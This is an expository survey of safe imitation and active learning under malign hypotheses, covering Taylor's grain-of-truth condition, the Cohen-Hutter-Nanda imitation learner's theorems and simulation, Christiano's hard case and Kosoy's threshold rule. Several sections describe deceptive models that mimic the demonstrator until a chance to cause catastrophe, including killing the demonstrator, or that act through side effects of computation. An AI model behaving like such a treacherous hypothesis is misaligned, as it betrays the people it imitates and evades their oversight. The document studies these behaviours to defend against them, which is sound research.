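They illustrate it with an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that it had learned to recognise brightness, because every photograph of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every photograph of an American one from a cloudy day. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told them that a program in his laboratory had similarly sorted microscope slides of insects by the size of the air bubbles,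 which differed from day to day. A learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would return ⊥ on the first bright picture of an American tank, and the user's label would eliminate the brightness hypothesis.

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which ruled out several familiar methods. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, and the other 5% could include a catastrophe. Most active learning theory assumes that future questions resemble past ones, which would be false if the Soviets repainted their tanks after learning that the classifier was in use.

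KWIK came nearest, but they objected that it has efficient algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes and that its guarantees need realizability. Under existing theory that relaxes realizability, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. They therefore suggested, crediting Christiano, that a system could keep one joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions instead of separate hypotheses. Such a system would be uncertain only about how to answer, which is also the only uncertainty that can be observed in an opaque predictor. They thought useful guarantees might be possible if the distribution contained a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others.

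### The grain-of-truth condition

Taylor gave the idea a mathematical form in a talk, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* reproduces. Let f be a complete assignment of yes-or-no answers to all questions. The system has a prior Q over these assignments. An unknown "true" prior P is the one it ought to have had, and the aim is to do almost as well, on average over P, as a system that knew P. Without some link between Q and P this is hopeless, so Taylor assumed that for some number k and every f,

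Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

Q must give every assignment at least 1/k of the weight that P gives it, but it may also put weight where P puts none. Equivalently, Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1/k, and some other distribution.

Suppose the pharmacist has yet to judge two combinations, A and B, so that there are four possible assignments.

| Answers for A and B | True prior P | System's prior Q | Minimum for Q if k = 4 |
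|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| safe, not safe | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| not safe, safe | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| not safe, not safe | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Q meets the condition with k = 4. Combination B is certainly unsafe under P, but Q gives "safe" a probability of 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70, so a system that simply followed Q would tell the customer to go ahead.

The system can use this condition to decide when to distrust Q. Summing the inequality over assignments shows that an answer with probability q under Q has probability at most kq under P. For B, Q gives "not safe" a probability of 0.30. With k = 4, the bound is above 1, so P could be certain that B is unsafe, and the system should ask. If Q had given "not safe" only 0.001, P could have given it at most 0.004, and the system could have answered "safe" at a known small risk. Replies can raise k. If the pharmacist says that A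 is safe, which had probability 0.9 under Q and 0.8 under P, k rises to at most 4 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5.

When P puts all its weight on one assignment, the condition reduces to realizability with w = 1/k. The system can then answer whenever Q gives the opposite answer a probability below 1/k. It will never be wrong, because the true assignment alone always has at least 1/k of Q's weight. The system queries only when Q gives the false answer a probability of at least 1/k, so each reply multiplies the true assignment's weight by at least 1/(1 − 1/k). That weight can rise only from 1/k to 1, so the system makes at most k ln k queries. For k = 1,000 the limit is about 6,900, compared with 999 for a learner with access to 1,000 separate hypotheses. The limit is about seven times higher because the system works from Q's probabilities alone.

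This doesn't solve Christiano's problem, because people are not that predictable. If P itself gives even odds on every new question, Q can never rule out either answer, so the system keeps asking for help even where P would be unsure. In the talk, Taylor reported only that unfinished work suggested a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in some settings, such as learning online from labelled examples.

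### The 2017 retrospective

Two follow-ups moved away from asking a person. *Online Learning 1* develops an idea of Taylor's in which each expert is a rule for correcting the learner's own prediction, such as "lower that estimate by a tenth". The learner looks for a prediction that the weighted experts, taken together, would leave unchanged. Its total loss then stays close to what it would have been with the best single correction always applied. This limit on total loss guarantees little about any one critical question. *Online Learning 2* addresses how to train a system to learn efficiently from rare catastrophes.

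By mid-2017 Taylor had stopped working on the agenda, and *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed her review of it among MIRI's research news. Inductive ambiguity was the only one of its eight problems on which she reported concrete ideas of her own. Looking back, she thought that line of work was probably a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident.

Her explanation covered the whole agenda. She and her co-authors had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, usually because an existing method was flawed and they had a vague sense that something better was possible. She had come to think it was better to choose problems that she strongly felt must have a solution. Most of the problems also lacked a clear mathematical criterion for a solution, which made it hard to make progress on them by theory alone. She now suspected that some central problems, including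 how to make induction benign, were philosophically confused, so formalising current ideas about them would fail.

None of this shows a flaw in the consensus rule. Taylor also wrote that she had spent most of the period on other work, although she officially led the project, so the slow progress is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Her judgement does fit the scores in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which rates each research area's yearly progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Logical uncertainty, where the researchers had expected solutions to exist, scored 5 for 2016. The two areas that contain most of the agenda's problems scored 1 and 2, and MIRI predicted a 1 for each in 2017.

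Taylor and two colleagues had by then turned to the source of the bad predictors, asking how procedures like Solomonoff induction produce misaligned agents and whether another form of induction could avoid this. In 2021, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published an imitation learner that, like the earlier schemes, tolerates bad predictors and asks for help when predictors disagree. It handles situations as they arise, compares the hypotheses with the most posterior weight, and defers to the human when they differ. They also proved a bound on its queries for a countable class of programs instead of a short list.

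## The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

In imitation learning, a program learns by copying a person, called the demonstrator. If the program learns to drive a car this way, its own actions partly determine what it sees next. If it drifts slightly toward the edge of the road, it reaches a position the demonstrator never got into, and it has no example of how to recover. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that shows how errors can multiply. If a program errs in a share ε of the situations the demonstrator meets, its errors over T steps on its own may add up to as much as T²ε. With one error in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is 100 errors, compared with 0.1 in the demonstrator's situations.

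Earlier proofs about imitation learning assumed that the world restarts. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. A relationship with a client can't be restarted, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients need. Their learner works in a world that never restarts, even for training. The world and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and respond to the whole history so far. At the start, the learner knows only a countable class of hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of which is true.

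### How the learner chooses an action

For any history, each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take. At each step, the learner follows this procedure.

1. It calculates the posterior weights of the hypotheses, using only the steps on which the demonstrator chose the action. Its own actions carry no information about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and works down the list. A hypothesis belongs to the plausible set if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it.
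3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives to that action. It takes the action with exactly that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

The designers choose α, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.1 and four hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The hypothesis at 0.3 has a third of the combined 0.9, so it is plausible. The one at 0.08 has only 8% of the combined 0.98, so neither it nor anything lighter is plausible. The plausible set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth heaviest hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. If α is 1, only the heaviest hypothesis is left, and the learner becomes a MAP predictor that never asks.

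Now suppose there are two plausible hypotheses and two possible actions, a and b.

| | Action a | Action b | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If hypothesis 1 is true, the demonstrator answers a query with action a 90% of the time. The total probability of a is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, and that of b is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Hypothesis 2, which may be malign, has therefore raised the probability of b from 0.10 to 0.13, the most it can do at this step. As long as the true hypothesis is plausible, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were acting, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

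Hypothesis 2 also tends to lose weight when it forces a query. If the two hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5 each, the weight of hypothesis 2 falls to 0.4 when the demonstrator picks a and rises to 0.8 when the demonstrator picks b. Since the demonstrator is more likely to pick a, the average weight of hypothesis 2 after the query is 0.44.

The rule doesn't need a tolerance for small differences, because when the hypotheses disagree slightly, the learner has only a slight chance of asking. If they disagree completely, as they did about the fatal combination of drugs, every minimum is zero and the learner is certain to ask.

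### A travel agency with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a toy problem in which the demonstrator, who works for a travel agency, chooses what kind of restaurant to recommend to each of three clients. At each step, client 1 asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise nobody asks. For each request, the demonstrator ticks or leaves blank four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a setting that looks good on Instagram. Most clients want some variety, so she ticks each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client.

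A hypothesis specifies all 12 of these probabilities, so there are 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits if some other set of four probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the set the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after being recommended one restaurant without a star.

With α set to 10<sup>−14</sup>, the learner made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. It queried on about 1.5% of all steps, but this understates how much it relied on the demonstrator, since most steps involve no request and every hypothesis agrees that the demonstrator then does nothing. At the frequencies above, requests come on three steps in eight, or about 12,288 steps per run, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the recommendations.

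The paper also shows the learner's state at step 1,000 of one run. One possible recommendation for client 2 has the Michelin star and Instagram features but not the other two. The hypothesis with the most posterior weight gives this combination a probability of 2/9, but another plausible hypothesis gives it only 1/9, so the learner recommends it with probability 1/9. Applying the same rule to all 16 combinations, with the posterior weights in the paper, gives a 63% chance that the learner would query the demonstrator when client 2 makes a request.

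A rough calculation explains why the runs took nearly 500 queries. If the demonstrator ticks a feature two times in three, the learner drops the value 1/3 only once it is about 10<sup>14</sup> times less likely than 2/3. That takes 46.5 doublings of the odds. Each tick doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each blank halves them, so an answer adds a third of a doubling on average. The learner therefore needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The real figure is somewhat higher because each client has up to four uncertain features, and the learner keeps asking until it has settled them all.

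### What the five theorems guarantee

Let A be the number of available actions and w the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Theorem 1 limits the query probability θ, added up over all steps of an endless run:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ S, where S = A · α<sup>−3</sup> · (24/w + 12).

E denotes the expected value. Because the sum is finite, the query probability must shrink toward zero, but the number of queries may keep growing. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 2 million in the first trillion. In general, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most S<sup>1/3</sup> · t<sup>2/3</sup>. This is weaker than a KWIK bound, which puts a fixed limit on the number of queries over the learner's lifetime.

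Theorem 2 shows that the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, the true hypothesis has at most a one in 1,000 chance of dropping out, however long the learner runs. As with the predictor of Lattimore and colleagues, this holds because the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that is at best fair. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, note that this limit on how far the true hypothesis's weight can fall is tight.

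The remaining theorems apply to runs in which the true hypothesis always stays plausible. Theorem 3 compares the probability with which the learner itself takes each action, i(a), with the demonstrator's probability, d(a):

E[Σ (Σ<sub>a</sub> |i(a) − d(a)|)³] ≤ S / (1 − α/w).

The outer sum runs over steps and the inner one over actions. The result follows from Theorem 1. When the true hypothesis is plausible, i(a) is never larger than d(a), so the gaps at any step add up to θ. In the example above, the gaps are 0.3 for action a and 0 for action b. As the query probability falls, the learner's own choices converge to the demonstrator's.

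Small gaps can still compound over a long run, so Theorem 4 compares whole sequences of events. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the learner and not the demonstrator was choosing the actions. After t steps,

KL ≤ S<sup>1/3</sup> · t<sup>2/3</sup> / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Since t<sup>2/3</sup> grows more slowly than t, the divergence per step tends to zero, but the total may keep growing. When a reader of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* asked how much data would bring the divergence below a given small number, Cohen replied that no amount of data makes his bound approach zero.

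The proof of Theorem 4 uses a loose bound at each step, replacing the divergence at that step with θ, which is always at least as large. In the example with actions a and b, the true divergence is about 0.005 and θ is 0.3.

Theorem 5 is the main safety result. Let B be any event in the first t steps, such as the loss of a client, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that B happens under the learner, in a run where the true hypothesis stays plausible, is at most

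t²S / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x<sup>1/3</sup>))³, where x = t²S / 27p.

This limit falls toward zero as p does, but only polylogarithmically, roughly as 1/(ln(1/p))³. For extremely rare events, p must have more than twice as many zeros after the decimal point to make the limit ten times smaller.

The rate is slow because the factor 1 + θ multiplies from step to step. If the learner met the situation with actions a and b three times in a row, the demonstrator would choose b every time with probability 0.001, and the learner would end up with b every time with probability 0.0022. Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, so a rare event could coincide with a run in which the learner queries far more than usual and the product of these factors becomes large.

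Unlike earlier guarantees, this one does not assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that people tolerate one-in-ten mishaps but keep devastating events far below a 1% chance. A one-in-a-billion event may therefore be much worse than anything that happens regularly, and we should worry much more if its probability rises to 1% than if the probability of a 1% event rises to 2%.

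Theorem 5 does not cover runs in which the true hypothesis drops out, and the probability of such a run may be as high as α/w. Designers who want to keep the probability of a catastrophe below one in a trillion therefore need α to be less than a trillionth of w, even if the demonstrator would never cause that catastrophe.

### Where the cube comes from

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with an easier task, in which the learner predicts a sequence and sees every symbol. At each step, the learner takes the n hypotheses with the highest posterior weight and averages their predictions by that weight. This average is the MAP predictor when n = 1 and the Bayes mixture when it includes every hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues proved that its total expected squared error is at most 6/w + 3 for every n.

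To do this, the proof gives the top n hypotheses a combined score, which is the sum of each one's prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far. This score is always at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the data, and never more than the probability that the mixture gave. Different hypotheses can enter the top n after each symbol, so the score may grow faster than a true probability distribution would allow. The two limits keep the total extra growth to at most 1/w in expectation. The rest of the proof shows that the average's errors come from this growth and from a term of size ln(1/w).

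The next step is to get from averages to single hypotheses. Comparing the average of the top n hypotheses with the average of the top n − 1 isolates the nth, but it magnifies errors. If the nth hypothesis has a tenth of the combined weight and both averages are within 0.01 of the truth, the hypothesis may be off by as much as 0.19. Every plausible hypothesis has at least a share α of the combined weight, so errors grow by a factor of at most about 2/α. Squaring the errors makes this factor of order 1/α², and summing over as many as 1/α plausible hypotheses gives the factor α<sup>−3</sup>.

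If the learner saw the demonstrator's choice at every step, this argument would limit the sum of θ² to S. But the learner sees the choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, so it gets evidence against the wrong hypotheses only that often. The proof therefore limits the sum of θ × θ², or θ³. Watching the demonstrator at every step would give a better guarantee but save the demonstrator no work.

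### The proved limits and the simulation

The theorems depend on w, and the paper does not give the prior for its simulation, but the posterior weights at step 1,000 show that it must have been uniform. Client 2 always got a Michelin star, and the hypotheses that put the probability of a star at 2/3 had fallen behind those that put it at 1 by a factor of 2<sup>25.74</sup>. That equals (3/2)<sup>44</sup>, the effect of 44 answers that all ticked the star, so neither value had an initial advantage. The other weights fit the same pattern, so w is 1/531,441.

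With 17 possible actions (16 combinations of ticks and doing nothing) and α at 10<sup>−14</sup>, Theorem 1 gives

S = 17 × 10<sup>42</sup> × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>50</sup>.

In the simulation, the sum of the cubed query probabilities averaged at most about 487, because the probabilities add up to the expected number of queries and cubing a probability never increases it. The proved limit is therefore at least 47 orders of magnitude above the observed value. The corresponding bound on queries is 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> for a run of 32,768 steps. It falls below one query per step only after about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> steps, which would take about 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> years at a billion steps a second.

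Theorem 2 gives a much better limit, because it caps the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out at 10<sup>−14</sup> × 531,441, or about one in 190 million. The designers can make this chance as small as they like through their choice of α, but Theorem 1 suggests that doing so could take an extremely large number of answers. The next table compares Theorem 1's limit with the rough calculation of how many answers the learner needs about each client.

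| α | Chance that the true hypothesis drops out, at most | Theorem 1's limit S | Answers needed per client, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5% | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 70 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.05% | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 90 |
| 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.0005% | 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 110 |
| 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.0000005% | 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 140 |

Each time α falls by a factor of 1,000, S grows by a factor of a billion, but the learner needs only about 30 more answers per client. The number of queries in this example therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The toy problem is easy because every answer gives evidence about every uncertain feature of that client, and no hypothesis deviates only at a special moment. A set of malign hypotheses that deviate one at a time would require many more queries, so the theorem cannot guarantee a number close to 487.

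Theorem 5 has no practical use at this scale. For a run of 32,768 steps, its limit falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than one in 10 to the power of 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A simpler argument gives a better limit, though still a useless one. Since θ is never more than 1, each step can at most double an event's probability, so the learner makes the event at most 2<sup>32,768</sup> times as likely, or about 10<sup>9,864</sup>. The clients stayed because the learner's behaviour was close to the demonstrator's, and the theorem is too loose to explain that.

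### What a small prior weight costs

Theorem 2 is informative only if α is smaller than w, which makes the limit in Theorem 1 larger than it first appears. If the designers accept a chance δ of losing the true hypothesis, they set α to δw, and the formula for S then gives approximately 24A/(δ³w⁴). Halving w makes this limit 16 times larger. For a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the factor 1/w⁴ alone is about 10<sup>120</sup>.

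Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness of their approach. They consider their learner's dependence on w closer to the MAP predictor's than to the Bayes mixture's. They reached the factor α<sup>−3</sup> by what they call a fairly circuitous route and did not know whether a better one exists. A related bound compares the learner's chance of a catastrophe with the demonstrator's. In the online discussion, Cohen was 75% confident that this bound's weakness came from the proof technique and not from the algorithm. Christiano wanted the ratio to be at most 1 + ε for a small ε. Cohen thought the learner could probably achieve that, but he had not proved it.

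Their remedy for the quartic dependence is pre-training, in which the demonstrator chooses the first N actions and the designers then use the resulting posterior weights as the prior. Whenever hypotheses holding half of the weight confidently predict the wrong action, the true hypothesis's weight nearly doubles. Twenty such steps can raise it from one in a million to nearly 1, which would lower the limit by a factor of about 10<sup>24</sup>.

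In the simulation, the heaviest hypothesis had a posterior weight of about 0.8 by step 1,000. If that hypothesis was the true one, and the designers had started a new analysis at that step with α set to a thousandth of its weight, S would have been about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> instead of 2.2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. The smaller value is still far more than the number of steps in the run, because the factor α<sup>−3</sup> remains.

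Pre-training works only if the false hypotheses make mistakes during it. If they make mistakes one at a time, each step removes a single hypothesis, and the true one's weight hardly changes. Malign hypotheses may make no mistakes until pre-training is over. In the discussion, Christiano and Cohen disagreed mainly about how much weight the malign hypotheses would have left compared with the true one.

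### Choosing α without knowing w

Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w, since the answer depends entirely on the prior.

Underestimating w and overestimating it have different consequences. Suppose the designers believe that w is 10<sup>−6</sup> and set α to 10<sup>−9</sup>. If w is really 10<sup>−4</sup>, they have been more careful than necessary, and Theorem 1's limit is a million times larger than it had to be. If w is 10<sup>−10</sup>, α/w is 10, and Theorem 2 guarantees nothing.

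A reader of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gave an example of what could then go wrong. There are 10<sup>10</sup> hypotheses with equal prior weight. One is true, and each of the others describes an agent with its own goal that behaves exactly like the demonstrator until it has a chance to kill them. All of them fit the data equally well, so their posterior weights stay equal. If α is 10<sup>−4</sup>, the plausible set contains only 10<sup>4</sup> hypotheses, and the true one has a one in a million chance of being among them. When the chance to kill comes, the plausible hypotheses almost certainly all agree, and the learner kills the demonstrator without asking. If α is 10<sup>−11</sup>, the set contains all 10<sup>10</sup> hypotheses, including the true one, which disagrees, so the learner queries instead. Cohen confirmed that with a small enough α, the true hypothesis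 is as likely to stay in the set as the designers wish.

In the reader's variation on the first case, every query after the demonstrator's death returns the action of doing nothing. Hypotheses that predict anything else lose weight, and the learner eventually concludes that the demonstrator's policy is to do nothing. As with a KWIK learner that has the wrong hypotheses, counting queries would not reveal this failure, because Theorem 1 holds for any value of α.

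An advantage of this design is that the designers have to guess only w. In an exchange with Kosoy about her related algorithms, Cohen pointed out that α does not depend on the number of dangers in the environment or on how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each one.

Bengio and colleagues used the same kind of plausible set to block risky actions in a small simulated game. With α close to 1, the system rarely rejected an action and often ended the game in disaster, while with α close to 0 it rejected almost everything. Designers can't use the theorems to determine in advance where a useful value lies between these extremes.

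### When no hypothesis matches the demonstrator

The guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes the demonstrator. Her moods and private thoughts need not break that assumption, because a hypothesis only has to give the right probabilities for her actions given the recorded history, and it can represent whatever remains unpredictable as randomness. Cohen also argued in the announcement that imitation avoids a familiar problem with modelling the whole world, which is that the model would have to include the computer it runs on. The imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models.

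Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a certain bad event, the learner probably rarely causes it either, but they do not prove this.

The travel agency example shows what can happen without realizability. Suppose the demonstrator picks a Michelin star for client 1 half the time, a probability that no hypothesis allows. Ticks and blanks are then equally common, so the odds between 1/3 and 2/3 move up and down at random. It takes about 2,200 answers on average for the odds to drift 47 doublings in one direction, at which point one of the two values drops out of the plausible set. If 1/3 drops out, all the remaining hypotheses agree on 2/3. The learner then stops asking about client 1 and recommends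 a star two times in three, and because it learns only from queries, it never corrects the error.

### An environment that does not react to who acts

Unlike Theorems 1 to 3, Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the environment and the demonstrator are "fair". An environment is fair if it responds to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator is fair if her choices don't depend on which of the earlier actions were the learner's. Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that it is unclear what imitation would achieve if the world responded differently to the same action depending on who chose it.

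Real situations can easily be unfair. A client may trust a recommendation less after learning that a program wrote it. A demonstrator who has left the last 50 requests to the learner may have lost track of what a client likes, and may choose differently than if she had handled them all. Even if the learner copies her choices accurately, events could then unfold in a way they never would have with her in charge throughout.

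Kosoy raised a more adversarial version in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She noted that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Another commenter pointed out that the approach doesn't protect against malign hypotheses that act through the physical side effects of the computation rather than its output, and thought the best known protection was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read them. None of the five theorems covers such attacks, because they treat a hypothesis only as a source of probabilities.

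### Later work on the bounds

When they announced the paper, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wrote that their bounds could probably be much tighter and asked for help improving them. The later papers closest to this design use its guarantees without improving Theorem 1. Bengio and colleagues restate Theorem 2 and extend it from imitation to estimates of harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, quote the finite sum of cubes unchanged and propose using the imitator to limit what a stronger agent may do.

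Other researchers have proved limits on queries for imitation learners that restart. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the total number of queries over many rounds, each with a fixed number of steps. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also learns from repeated episodes, and its training stops after a fixed number of queries. In a world that never restarts, a learner with such a limit would eventually face a disputed choice without help. The cubic bound therefore still seems to be the best available for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's setting.

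One reader of the announcement raised an objection that a tighter bound would not overcome. An imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon it once another method produced a more capable system. One possible answer is Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, in which each new system learns to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous one. The reader worried that small departures from the demonstrator would accumulate over many rounds of imitation. Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds should chain together but agreed that they would grow.

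The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run on a realistic class of hypotheses. With the paper's example class, the programs that run in linear time, it is computable in principle, but at every step it would have to weigh an enormous number of programs against the whole history. Bengio and colleagues expect approximating the plausible set to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone, since the learner must find every hypothesis above the threshold, including those with very little weight. The 2024 paper on limiting stronger agents calls a practical approximation an open question and treats an ensemble of neural networks as at best a step in that direction.

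## Kosoy's threshold rule and how many queries malign hypotheses can force

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's upper bound on their learner's queries rises steeply as w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, gets smaller. A better proof might reduce the rise, but the number of queries must still grow if the learner is to avoid every catastrophe. Paul Christiano explained why in 2021, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, using a case in which the demonstrator never behaves randomly. Vanessa Kosoy replied with a rule whose query count depends on the weight of the malign hypotheses rather than the weight of all the wrong ones.

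### Christiano's hard case

The learner has N equally weighted hypotheses, one true and N − 1 bad, and faces N decisions. On one critical decision, every bad hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator would take the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts a refusal. On each other decision, the action is fine, but a different bad hypothesis predicts a refusal. The learner doesn't know which decision is critical. In this example with four hypotheses, D is true and decision 3 is critical.

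| Decision | A | B | C | D (true) | Dropped after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | act | act | act | A |
| 2 | act | refuse | act | act | B |
| 3 | act | act | act | refuse | C |
| 4 | act | act | refuse | act | none left to drop |

Every row has one "refuse", and the learner can't tell from the row whether it comes from the true hypothesis. If the learner follows the majority, it may cause the catastrophe. Always following the lone "refuse" would let any bad hypothesis veto any action, and refusing can also be deadly, for example when a patient urgently needs a medicine. The learner therefore has to query until the replies have removed every bad hypothesis.

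Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't quite alike, because the replies remove hypotheses along the way, but he accepted the conclusion. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner makes up to 999 queries, or about 500 on average if the critical decision is equally likely at any point. Since w is 1/N, the worst-case count grows as 1/w, as it does for KWIK learners. Christiano thought the weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2 to the power of −10<sup>14</sup>, so a count of 1/w would be hopeless.

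### Why most wrong hypotheses fail together

Cohen found the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of real learning. He expected that if the learner's first observation were the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the hypotheses heavier than the truth would predict something else and be ruled out. As long as observations keep removing hypotheses at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, and Cohen wasn't convinced that this phase ever ends.

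If the early phase does end, the remaining hypotheses can predict correctly and err on purpose, each at its own step. By then the true hypothesis has a much larger share of the weight, which Cohen put at roughly the ratio of its starting weight to that of the malign hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight w of 2<sup>−1,000</sup> and the malign hypotheses together start with 2<sup>−980</sup>. The early phase takes about 1,000 queries if each reply halves the remaining weight, and the malign hypotheses can then force about 2<sup>20</sup>, or a million, rather than the 2<sup>1,000</sup> that the hard case would have suggested.

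Even the logarithmic count is large at Christiano's figure for w, which requires 100 trillion halvings. A yes-or-no reply provides at most about one halving on average, while a paragraph of text can provide hundreds, so the number of queries depends on the kind of replies the demonstrator gives.

Christiano accepted that the number of queries would be logarithmic "for a while", but replied that the theorem would then prove only a small part of what was needed, because someone would still have to prove that the wrong hypotheses fail together. Cohen agreed, and warned that a formal version might amount to restating his English argument in symbols and labeling it "Assumption 2".

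### The threshold rule

Kosoy first assumed that malign hypotheses have little weight and that it is safe to follow any other hypothesis at any step. She noticed that this was "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, one harmless hypothesis might have the pharmacist unlock the medicine cabinet for a delivery, and another might send the pharmacist to lunch. Following one and then the other would leave the cabinet open and unattended.

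In her later sketch, Kosoy therefore makes her assumption about whole predictors. She considers two possible answers, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. An ordinary predictor outputs the answer with more weight behind it. Here δ and ε are weights, unlike in the KWIK framework. Kosoy makes four assumptions.

1. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, which the designers know. The learner discards every lighter hypothesis at the start.
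2. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, which the designers also know.
3. Any predictor that uses a part of the prior containing no malign hypotheses is safe.
4. Replacing a safe prediction with a query never makes the behaviour unsafe.

At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that no reply has contradicted. The total is p<sub>0</sub> for those that predict 0 and p<sub>1</sub> for those that predict 1.

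- If p<sub>0</sub> is more than ε above p<sub>1</sub>, or if p<sub>1</sub> is zero, the learner outputs 0.
- If p<sub>1</sub> is more than ε above p<sub>0</sub>, or if p<sub>0</sub> is zero, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise, it queries.

The learner does not rescale the weights after a reply. If it did, the malign share could rise above ε as other hypotheses dropped out.

Cohen explained why the outputs are safe. Malign hypotheses can shift the difference between the two sides by at most ε. If 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead without them. If nothing opposes 0, the honest (non-malign) hypotheses also predict 0. Every output is therefore the one the honest hypotheses alone would give, which is safe by the third assumption. The queries are harmless by the fourth assumption.

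As ε goes from 0 to 1, the rule ranges between two designs from earlier sections. At 0, it is the weighted majority vote, except that the learner asks when there is an exact tie. At 1, no lead is large enough, so the learner answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, as under the consensus rule.

### Deriving the number of queries

The learner queries only if both sides have some weight and the difference is at most ε. Let P be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses. The heavier side then has at most (P + ε)/2, and since the reply removes one side, at most (P + ε)/2 is left. Each query therefore at least halves the part of P that lies above ε. Since P starts at no more than 1, after k queries

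P ≤ ε + 2<sup>−k</sup>.

After log₂(1/ε) queries, P is at most 2ε. Every remaining hypothesis has weight at least δ, so there are at most 2ε/δ of them, and each further query removes at least one. The total number of queries is at most log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ, which Kosoy writes as O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

With ε = 2<sup>−10</sup> and δ = 2<sup>−20</sup>, the learner starts with at most 2<sup>20</sup> hypotheses, and their number falls as follows.

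| Queries so far | Total weight left, at most | Hypotheses left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 0.0322 | 33,760 |
| 10 | 0.00195 | 2,047 |
| 15 | 0.00101 | 1,055 |
| 20 | 0.00098 | 1,024 |

After ten queries, at most 2,046 more can follow, so the limit is 2,056. Counting from the last row instead lowers the limit to 20 + 1,023 = 1,043. The consensus rule might need 1,048,575 queries for the same set of hypotheses.

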